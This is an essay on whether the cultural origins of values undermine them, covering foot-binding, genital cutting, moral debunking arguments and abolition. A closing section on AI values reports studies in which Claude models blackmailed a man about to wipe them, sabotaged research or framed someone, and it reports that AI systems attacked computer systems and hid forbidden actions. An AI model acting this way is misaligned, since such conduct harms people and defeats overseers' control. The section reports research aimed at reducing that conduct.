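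Demand for girls' labor may have been a bigger cause of foot-binding than the marriage market. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who interviewed elderly women in rural China, argue in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) that binding kept girls sitting at home to spin and weave, and that it ended when factory cloth made that work unprofitable. On either explanation, families bound girls' feet mainly to secure them a good marriage or to keep them working, which would explain why families gave up the practice so readily.

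### Female genital cutting

Mackie applied the same theory to female genital cutting, which more than 230 million living women and girls have undergone, according to a 2024 UNICEF estimate. He proposed that communities could end the practice through public pledges like those of the Chinese associations, and many campaigns adopted the idea.

If female genital cutting is purely a matter of coordination, nearly all families in a community should do it or nearly none should. Efferson and colleagues (2015) tested this in 45 communities in the Gezira region of Sudan. Families there usually colour a girl's feet with henna when she is cut, so the researchers could estimate how common cutting was without relying only on parents' reports. Rates in many communities fell between the two extremes, with no gap in the middle where a tipping point would be expected. Attitudes to cutting also varied widely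 between families in the same community.

Intermediate rates in some places could still fit the coordination theory, because a village may contain several groups that marry among themselves. However, Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues (2011) also found that marriage was not the main pressure behind cutting in Senegal and the Gambia. Women there more often described it as a way for girls to gain acceptance and respect among other women.

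The Sudanese results are consistent with families influencing one another. Suppose that, whatever others did, 40% of families in a community would cut their daughters and 30% would refuse, while the remaining 30% do what most families do. The community's cutting rate can then settle at either 70% or 40%. Communities with other mixtures would settle at other rates, so rates across a region could vary smoothly even if nearly a third of families were following the majority. A public pledge might lower this community's rate from 70% to 40%, but would not bring it to zero.

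The 40% in this example would cut their daughters without any pressure, which is roughly the test for having internalised a norm. Some may see cutting as a means to something else, perhaps health or religious purity. To reach such families, a campaign has to change what they believe or value, not just what they expect their neighbours to do. Sonja Vogt, Efferson and colleagues (2016) tried this with films in which members of a Sudanese family argue about whether to cut their girls. The films improved viewers' attitudes to uncut girls, and one film had a fairly lasting effect. The experiment measured attitudes, so it did not show whether viewers' daughters were less likely to be cut.

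## Whether a cultural origin undermines a value's claim to be right

Parents in rural China may have bound their daughters' feet to keep them working at the spinning wheel. That would explain why they approved of the custom, but it would not settle whether they were right to. Explaining a value means finding out what caused people to hold it, while justifying it means giving reasons to think it correct. Someone who rejects a belief purely because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy, as would someone who rejected a proof because the mathematician who found it acted out of spite.

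But origins sometimes matter. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief could still be true (one species of baobab does come from Australia), but she no longer has any justification for it. A woman who discovers that she values honour only because her neighbours did may be in the same position. That depends on whether what led her neighbours to value honour had anything to do with honour being worth valuing. A debunking argument tries to show that it didn't.

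### From natural selection to culture

The best-known debunking argument is about genes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs it against moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, even after careful reflection. In outline:

1. Natural selection has had a very large influence on what people value. Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, for example, and ancestors who neglected their children would have left few descendants.
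2. If realism is true, this influence either had nothing to do with moral truth or pushed people towards it.
3. If it had nothing to do with moral truth, most human values are probably mistaken. A boat that drifts with the wind and tides might reach Bermuda, but only by luck.
4. It did not push people towards moral truth, because there is a better explanation of why these values spread. They led people to act in ways that helped them survive and reproduce.
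5. So if realism is true, most human values are probably mistaken.

Street finds this conclusion far-fetched and therefore rejects realism. A realist is most likely to dispute the fourth step by saying that our ancestors evolved to see moral truths because seeing them was useful. Street replies that the belief that one should return favours would have been useful even if it were not true, because it got people to return them. It works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. If humans had evolved to live more like lions, males might feel called upon to kill other males' offspring, and females might not hold it against them.

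According to Street, the same argument works for any cause that has influenced values enough and explains them better than moral truth does. A cultural version might go like this:

1. People learned most of their moral values from others.
2. Those values became common because they won approval, suited powerful people or strengthened the groups that held them.
3. A value can do all of this whether or not it is right.
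4. So the fact that a value is common, or seems obvious to people who grew up with it, is not evidence that it is right.

This conclusion is weaker than Street's, since it implies only that a value needs some other support. But the argument for it has better evidence. *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* describes the histories in evolutionary debunking arguments as "how-possibly" stories, meaning accounts of how moral beliefs might have arisen. Researchers know much more about how values have spread in recent centuries. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, therefore advises debunkers to draw on other kinds of history as well as evolution.

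The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that a cultural explanation discredits a value. He thought a belief does not become less plausible just because it helped a community flourish. Cofnas replies that it makes no difference whether people inherit a belief through genes or through teaching. On his view, if they hold it only because it helped earlier believers survive, its truth does not help explain why they hold it.

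David Enoch has given realists a better answer. Suppose survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favours beliefs that promote survival, so it will tend to favour some true beliefs about what is good, even though nobody evolved to detect moral truth. A similar answer could apply to culture if flourishing communities are good. Street's argument implies that Enoch cannot simply assume survival is good, because natural selection would have made people believe this whether or not it were true. Enoch can reply that people also have to rely on their eyes to check their eyesight. Even if his assumption is right, it supports only some values. A norm that helps a group conquer its neighbours may strengthen the group without benefiting anyone else, or even most of its members.

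### Whether the world is learning moral truths

Other realists think that culture has changed partly because people have reasoned about morality. Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that history provides evidence of this. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery, once legal in much of the world, is now illegal in every country. By modern standards, no country was a democracy in 1800, but about half were by the time Huemer wrote. Torture, conquest and racial segregation have become much less respectable.

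Huemer argues that changes such as the end of slavery, votes for women and the decline of torture all move towards treating people as equals, respecting their dignity and avoiding needless violence. He calls this outlook liberalism. Industrialisation might explain why slavery ended, but the other changes would then need their own explanations, and it would be a coincidence if all these causes pushed in the same direction. If liberalism is true and people can gradually discover this, a single explanation would account for all the changes.

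In Huemer's account, people can discover which values are right without escaping their culture. A few people in each generation get slightly closer to the right values than their neighbours and persuade them, and the next generation starts from there. John Locke, for example, argued that Christians should tolerate other religions but was unwilling to tolerate atheists. Once people had accepted his view, it was easier for others to extend tolerance to atheists.

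Huemer also denies that learning a belief from one's culture makes it unjustified. Most people who know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old could not say how anyone worked this out. They trust their society's experts. Ancient Egyptians did the same when they believed that Sky and Moisture had produced the Earth, but modern experts used a reliable method. Huemer argues that someone can likewise know from her upbringing that slavery is wrong, provided that her society reached this view by a reliable process.

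The analogy's main weakness is that geologists can test a method of dating rocks against other methods, but it is hard to test a method of moral discovery without assuming some moral beliefs. The reformers Huemer describes succeed partly because they tend to be intelligent people in influential professions, such as writers and professors. In the early twentieth century, many such people in Britain and the United States supported eugenics. Later reformers rejected it, as Huemer would expect, but the influence of educated people explains the spread of support for eugenics and the spread of opposition to it equally well.

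It is also unclear how much values have converged. In surveys since 1981, countries' values have mostly moved further apart, especially on personal freedom. Huemer could reply that he is talking about centuries, and that even illiberal governments no longer defend slavery. The blog post *Testing Moral Progress* argues that history shows change rather than convergence, and that growing wealth explains the change better than moral discovery does. Huemer objects to a similar explanation by pointing out that rich aristocrats were seldom liberal. But a society's wealth can have different effects from a person's. For instance, people in rich societies have far fewer children than people in poor ones, even where rich and poor people in the same society have about the same number.

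Cofnas accepts that there has been a trend towards liberalism and explains it without appealing to moral discovery. Most people dislike being bullied, robbed or killed, so majorities have tended to demand better treatment whenever they had enough power to get it. One group's success then encourages others. Two years after French revolutionaries declared the rights of man, for example, Olympe de Gouges wrote a declaration of the rights of woman. Better policing and greater prosperity also make violence rarer, which makes people more sensitive to it and more willing to sympathise with strangers.

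On this view, some apparent changes in values are really changes in what people can achieve. The Yanomamö of the Amazon have fought one another for generations, but a warrior told an anthropologist that they were tired of fighting but could not trust the other side to stop. A government that punished attackers could bring them peace without changing their opinion of war. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) similarly argues that antirealists can explain the trend better than Huemer can. Hopster thinks that trade and communication lead societies towards a shared outlook, and that this outlook is now fairly liberal partly by accident.

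A calculation shows how much these rival explanations matter. Suppose someone gives realism a 50% chance before considering the trend, and thinks the trend was 80% likely if realism is true and 10% likely if it is false. Her confidence in realism should then rise to 89%. If Cofnas persuades her that the trend was about 60% likely even if realism is false, her confidence should rise only to 57%.

Self-interest explains why oppressed people demand rights better than it explains why others support those demands when they stand to lose by it. Cofnas attributes much of this support to empathy. He argues that empathy does not reveal moral truth, because it evolved to make people help relatives and those who might return the favour. Colin Marshall thinks that empathy is one way people perceive what is wrong. Eyes also evolved because they helped animals to reproduce, and they are reliable because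 they would have been useless if they had not been fairly accurate. Empathy had to be accurate about whether someone was suffering, but a realist needs a further argument to show that it is also accurate about whether suffering is bad.

### Whether early rule-makers could have known what was right

Cofnas also considers whether moral knowledge could have entered people's genes through culture. In Boehm's theory, the majorities that controlled early human bands punished bullies, thieves and men who hoarded meat, sometimes by killing them. Over thousands of generations, people would have evolved consciences suited to the rules. Ordinary natural selection has no goal, but these bands had an idea of the society they wanted. If they had worked out by reasoning that everyone deserved respect and made rules accordingly, people today could have inherited moral intuitions that came from moral knowledge.

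Cofnas thinks it possible but unlikely that our ancestors were acting on moral knowledge when they shared meat and overthrew tyrants. They already disliked being hungry or dominated, as other primates do, and this is enough to explain what they did. A moral realist who thinks moral knowledge guided them has to accept a large coincidence, that morality happened to require just what their evolved desires would have led them to do anyway.

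The coincidence disappears if moral facts are facts about what serves people's interests. Rules against bullying would then be right because they protect people from harm, and the people who made them for that reason would have understood at least part of morality. But this realism is more modest than the kind Cofnas attacks, because it makes what is right depend partly on what people need and want.

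### Progress without independent moral truths

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks that morality can improve without getting closer to any independent truth. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he treats ethics as a social technology that early humans developed because they often failed to respond to one another's needs, which led to conflict. A moral code improves when it solves this problem better, just as a knife improves when it cuts better. On this view, debunking arguments lose much of their force, because Kitcher doesn't claim that moral codes describe independent facts.

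Kitcher treats ethics as a technology for solving a problem, but it is difficult to say what that problem is. A moral code that unites a village through contempt for the next village may solve the original problem very well. There are good reasons to agree with Kitcher that ethics should respond to everyone's needs, but the history of the technology does not provide them.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to explain why concern for outsiders grows in some places and not in others. They argue that people evolved to respond flexibly to other groups, which could bring disease and violence but also trade and mates. In their view, people develop a morality that mostly protects their own group where outsiders seem dangerous, and become more inclusive where life is safe and prosperous. Huemer doubts that this response could have evolved, because prosperous societies are so recent. But Buchanan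 and Powell's argument only requires that some neighbours were more dangerous than others, which was surely true in the Pleistocene.

Cofnas objects that Buchanan and Powell's theory does not explain why women gained rights, since men did not oppress them out of fear of disease or attack. Men could ignore women's wishes because women had less power. Women's campaigns fit Cofnas's own theory better, while growing concern for animals, which cannot campaign, fits Buchanan and Powell's. Even if safety does make people more inclusive, this does not show which morality is correct, because fear may stop people from seeing that strangers matter, or comfort may let them forget why loyalty matters.

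Street's own solution is constructivism. In the version she sketches, something is good for a person to do if they would still judge it good after testing all their values against one another. A man who thinks he has reason to treat foreigners worse is mistaken if this belief would not survive the test. Culture and evolution supply the values he starts with, but on this view that is not a problem, because there is no truth independent of people's values that those values could fail to match. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Learning where table manners came from does not show that people are wrong about etiquette, because people's attitudes determine what counts as good manners.

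Relativists give a similar answer but look to the standards of a society rather than a person. Both views have uncomfortable implications. A constructivist has to say that a slaveholder whose values all supported slavery, even after full reflection, would be making no moral mistake. A simple relativist has to say that the first abolitionists were wrong and became right only when their society came to agree with them. Defenders of both views can reply that real people and societies are rarely so consistent. Slaveholding societies also had ideals of liberty and Christian brotherhood, which abolitionists could use to argue against slavery.

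### How Britain turned against slavery

Arguments against slavery existed long before abolition. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, condemned owning human beings, but for more than a thousand years no large movement took up his view. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that by the 1760s many Britons disapproved of slavery without trying to end it. The American Revolution made the subject harder to avoid. Britons mocked colonists who demanded liberty while owning slaves, and colonists blamed Britain for the slave trade. After Britain lost the war, opposing the trade became a way to show that the country still deserved moral respect.

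Many of the campaigners came from religious groups. Quakers had spent decades persuading their own members to give up slaves, and they made up nine of the twelve founders of the London committee that began the national campaign in 1787. But Christianity alone cannot explain abolition, since slaveholders quoted the Bible too. Campaigners also appealed to sympathy by distributing drawings of the conditions on slave ships.

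Historians disagree most about economic interest. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as the sugar colonies declined. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher replied that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament abolished it in 1807. If Drescher is right, Britain gave up a profitable trade. Interests still affected how slavery itself ended. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation under an 1833 act, and revolts by enslaved people, including a large one in Jamaica shortly before the act, had made the system more dangerous to maintain.

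Kwame Anthony Appiah emphasises status in *The Honor Code* (2010). He argues that slavery came to seem a stain on Britain's honour, and that British workers resented slavery because it associated manual labour with degradation. A worker who signed a petition against slavery for this reason was defending his own standing as well as the rights of enslaved people.

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and thinks abolition may well have been contingent, meaning that slavery could have remained common if history had gone differently. Huemer finds it hard to believe that so many countries abolished slavery by coincidence. But these countries did not decide independently. Britain used treaties and its navy to suppress the slave trade, and in 1850 its warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships. It would therefore be a mistake to count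 each abolition as a separate discovery, just as it would be to count each Latin American country as a separate test of the medieval Church's influence.

A value's dependence on historical accident does not by itself refute moral realism. A war can determine when scientists discover something without affecting whether it is true. Realists would have a bigger problem if informed people who had reasoned carefully could have gone on accepting slavery indefinitely. The history cannot show whether they could have, although defenders of slavery often relied on false claims, such as that enslaved people were content.

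### Criticism as argument

A child who is scolded learns what the adult disapproves of, but an argument also gives her something she can check for herself. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts named Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a reading of the state's new constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom on the ground that slavery contradicted this, and won. Cofnas thinks that she sued out of self-interest and probably won because Massachusetts already had a strong abolitionist movement. Both may be true, but neither weakens her argument, because the court still had to free her, reject the state's constitution or explain why it did not apply to her.

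Some experimental evidence suggests that arguments can change what people do. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2020) assigned students in four large philosophy classes to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. The share of larger campus food purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. The study doesn't prove that the reasoning itself made the difference, because the students could also watch a video, and discussion may have shown them what their classmates thought. A better test would give people strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion, from the same speaker, and see whether the strong ones had more effect in private.

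If people can revise their values for reasons, that limits any version of the cultural hypothesis in which they simply absorb whatever others reward, repeat or admire. But it fits a broader version, because people reason from premises they have mostly learned. Freeman, for example, used a constitutional principle that came from earlier political thinkers.

Street argues that reasoning therefore cannot rescue realism. People can only test some of their values against others, and if all of them came from a source unrelated to moral truth, the values they test with are as suspect as the values they are testing. Standards of reasoning, such as the expectation that a judge should treat similar cases alike, are partly learned too. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, sets out the common reply that if Street's argument defeats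 realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief. Anyone who finds that result absurd has grounds to doubt the argument. Street thinks the argument does extend to reasons for belief.

Learning a standard from one's culture does not make it unreliable, since people learn arithmetic that way too. But they need a way to tell when the standard misleads them. They often have one when a value depends on a factual belief, as when a family supports genital cutting because it thinks cutting is healthy. They can also notice when two of their values conflict. If someone's factual beliefs are true and her values are consistent, any mistake is harder to find by reasoning, and realists and constructivists still disagree about whether she could be wrong.

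### Hayek's case for tradition

A debunker trusts a value less because it spread by strengthening the groups that held it, but the economist Friedrich Hayek saw this as a reason to respect it. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argued that nobody designed most of the rules that large societies depend on, such as respecting property and keeping promises. He thought these rules had spread through competition between groups. A rule may therefore reflect the experience of many generations, even if nobody who follows it can explain its purpose.

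Hayek concluded that people should be slow to abandon a traditional rule just because they cannot see its purpose. He did not want to preserve every custom, and he thought people could criticise one rule by appealing to others. He objected to attempts to rebuild a whole morality from first principles, because the reformers' ability to reason is itself a product of the tradition they want to replace.

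Deferring to tradition is good advice about some practical methods. Hadza bow makers do not fully understand their own designs, and a clever newcomer who simplified a bow might well make it worse, but hunters would soon notice because they would miss. Many moral norms get no such test. Punishment can keep even a harmful norm in place, so a norm's age may show only that people have kept enforcing it.

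Competition between groups can favour bad rules. Cofnas argues that early farming societies became hierarchical and warlike, and destroyed or absorbed the more equal foragers around them. The average early farmer was probably worse off than a forager in many ways, but farming supported more people and larger armies. Hayek's argument implies that this success counts in favour of the farmers' rules, including those that kept most people subordinate. By the same reasoning, slavery would have seemed well tested for most of recorded history.

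Hayek's argument is most convincing when the people a rule burdens are free to leave or to change it. If many of them keep it anyway, it probably benefits them, even if they cannot say how. A girl with bound feet could do neither, so the fact that the custom lasted for centuries is poor evidence that it was good for her.

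## Whether AI systems could acquire values as people do

If people learn most of their values from their culture, a machine that learns from that culture's writing might acquire those values too. Some researchers expect this. Others think culture shapes people's values only because human brains reward particular things, and that a machine lacking those rewards would learn about human values without adopting them.

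### What Millidge and Byrnes conclude about AI

Millidge argues that a system trained on human language will form concepts such as honesty and cruelty, as a child does when she learns to predict what people say. The difficulty is then getting the system to act on them.

In 2019, leading AI researchers were still debating whether AI could understand human values, according to *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. At the time, many systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. Today's language models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, and they can discuss honesty as fluently as most people. This half of Millidge's argument therefore looks right. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks models also get many humanlike motivations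 from this stage of training.

Byrnes is less hopeful about agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. He thinks people follow norms largely because of Approval Reward, a proposed innate drive that makes real or imagined approval rewarding. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that these agents will lack the drive unless programmers write it into their reward functions, which nobody yet knows how to do.

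An ordinary reward would not have the same effect. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting her to notice it following rules, so it would have no reason to follow them when she can't see it. He thinks imagined disapproval can be enough to make people follow rules even when nobody is watching.

Millidge and Byrnes agree that a system could know what people value without caring about it, but they disagree about how people come to care. Byrnes thinks people need a dedicated social reward to turn a concept of right conduct into a motive, while Millidge thinks many kinds of reward would do. If Millidge is right, an AI with human concepts might need only suitable training to act on them. If Byrnes is right, the training would also need a kind of reward that engineers don't yet know how to build.

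Language models complicate this because they learn by imitating people. If people have Approval Reward, a model that imitates them well will behave to some extent as if it had the drive too. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because in 2025 he did not expect language models to lead to AI with general human-level abilities. His argument is therefore least informative about language models, the kind of AI that people now use most.

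*Human Values Are Contingent*, an online essay, argues that engineers could not simply raise an AI like a child. It suggests that empathy began when our ancestors used their own brains to guess what others were thinking. Someone who sees a rock land on another person's toe imagines the pain and winces. An AI has no human body and did not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about pain from the outside. On this view, a species with different brains would have reacted differently to every event in human history and developed a different culture.

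A language model can still learn from the outside that people wince, and even describe what the pain is like. The essay's argument is stronger as a warning that such knowledge can come without concern for the person who is hurt. The essay also points out that human values vary a great deal between individuals, which is a bad sign for engineers who need predictable results. The twin studies support this, since even children with human brains, raised in the same home, often end up with different values.

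### Training models on ethical writing

Experiments on language models show what it takes to get a system to act on concepts it already has. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Anthropic's model Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that a man there is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it has the chance to blackmail him. The researchers averaged the rate of misconduct over three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how different kinds of training affected Claude Sonnet 4. A token is a word or part of one.

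| Additional training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI refuses to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the AI's replies | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of that kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

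Examples of good behaviour alone were not enough, even when they closely resembled the test. Examples that included reasons worked much better. Training on advice was the most efficient, even though in those conversations the user faced the temptation and the AI only advised them. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test.

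The content of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude wrote the conversations, then revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this revision, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

In a separate experiment, a model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after it was trained on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories did not target blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, including the AI character's thoughts and its reasons for acting as it did.

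The model learned from these texts by predicting them, with no reward for behaving well. This fits Leibo and colleagues' theory that people decide how to act by asking what a person like them would do. The theory also fits the finding that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it were completing a story about some other AI. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude had learned from science fiction how such stories tend to go.

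Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that earlier training can change what a model learns from later training. They trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how an AI should behave, then gave them identical training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. Similarly, if parents praise two children for the same act, but one child has learned to see it as kind and the other as obedient, the praise may strengthen different values.

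A model might still lose what it learned by imitation once training begins to reward it for results. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with several versions of a smaller model. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, but that stage was designed to make the models less harmful, so it encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents. A harder test of Byrnes's worry would reward a model for breaking norms when it could get away with it. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

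The models also learned the constitution without fully adopting it. Those that remembered more of it tended to behave better, so they had done more than memorise it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A person can similarly know exactly what her church teaches without believing all of it.

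Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models, wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

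This is a general assessment rather than the result of one experiment, and it doesn't contradict the earlier work. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training barely carried over to new situations. They tested a limited set of scenarios, mostly on small and medium-sized models, and said they could not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without putting their reasoning into words, so a model's admirable explanation of an action may leave out what actually led to it.

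Neither source settles how people acquire values. If Byrnes is right that people care about norms because of an innate drive, what people write would be full of pride, shame and concern for others' opinions, and a model could learn from it to act accordingly without having the drive. Training on text could therefore work well in models even if Millidge is wrong about people. If a model generalised poorly, that wouldn't show that Byrnes is right either, because its training might have covered too few situations. Even people with human drives can be honest with friends and dishonest with strangers.

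A more direct test of the disputed premise would use agents that had never learned from human writing. Researchers could place them in a simulated society and give only some of them a reward for imagined approval. If the others also came to follow norms when nobody could observe them, the drive for such approval would not be necessary in principle, though human brains might still depend on it.

### Assistants that hold people to their past values

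AI systems can also influence the values of the people who use them. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values. They worry about value lock-in, in which people stay attached to old values after conditions have changed.

In the model, V is a list of numbers representing a person's current values, and M is the assistant's estimate of them. E is the list of values that would serve the person best in the current environment. At each step, the assistant updates its estimate:

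M ← M + λ(V − M)

This has the same form as the rule for the child whose parents praised her for sharing, with λ as the learning rate. The user's values change too:

V ← V + noise + s(N − V) + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The four additions to V represent different influences:

- Noise stands for small random changes as people explore new values.
- s(N − V) pulls people towards N, the average values of those they know.
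- α(M − V) pulls people towards the assistant's estimate, which it has built from their past values.
- w(E − V) pulls people towards the values that work best, as they learn from experience.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it mainly measures how strongly the assistant influences its user. If the best values change at a steady speed, and one ignores noise and other people, the user ends up lagging behind them by

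(1 + α/λ) / w steps

With the usual settings of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, someone without an assistant is 20 steps behind. An assistant with α = 0.1 doubles the lag to 40 steps, and one with α = 0.5 increases it to 120. If the assistant learns faster, with λ = 0.5 and α still at 0.1, the lag is only 24 steps.

The user may not notice the problem. The assistant's estimate is always 1/λ steps behind the user's values, or 10 steps with the usual settings, however strong its influence is. People in the model decide how much to use an assistant by how well it matches their values, so they keep relying on it even when its estimate and their own values are both far out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap worse by hiding any mismatch.

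They also simulated a sudden change in the best values. People with weakly influential assistants (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with strongly influential ones (α = 0.5) remained badly adapted. However, the equations imply that everyone eventually recovers if the environment then stays the same, so a single change causes a long delay rather than permanent lock-in. With the usual settings, the remaining distance ends up halving about every 14 steps without an assistant, 31 steps when α = 0.1 and 89 steps when α = 0.5.

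The delay can also affect institutions. In another version of the model, the environment itself moves towards people's average values, as laws might follow public opinion. If it does so as quickly as people learn from experience, it changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. Assistants with α equal to λ reduce this fraction from a half to a third.

These results follow from the equations, so they depend on whether assistants really pull people towards their past values. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI changed people's opinions, but these don't show that effect. In one, by Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024), short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. That AI moved people away from their earlier beliefs. An assistant could likewise introduce its user to new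 values, or to those its developers prefer.

The model also assumes that every environment has a best set of values, which may differ between groups. "Best" means most useful to the person under current conditions, so these values are more like a strategy for getting something else than a set of ends. People in the model give up a value when it stops being useful. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might keep it anyway, which counts as poor adaptation in the model.

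The assumption causes a practical problem for one proposed remedy, an assistant that reduces its influence when its user's values are far from E. This would require knowing which values were best. A faster learning rate avoids the problem because the assistant then has to track only what its user values now.

Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not making ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. If a government began rewarding people for informing on their neighbours, E would move towards betrayal. An assistant that held its user to her old loyalties would lower her score in the model, but she might be right to keep them.
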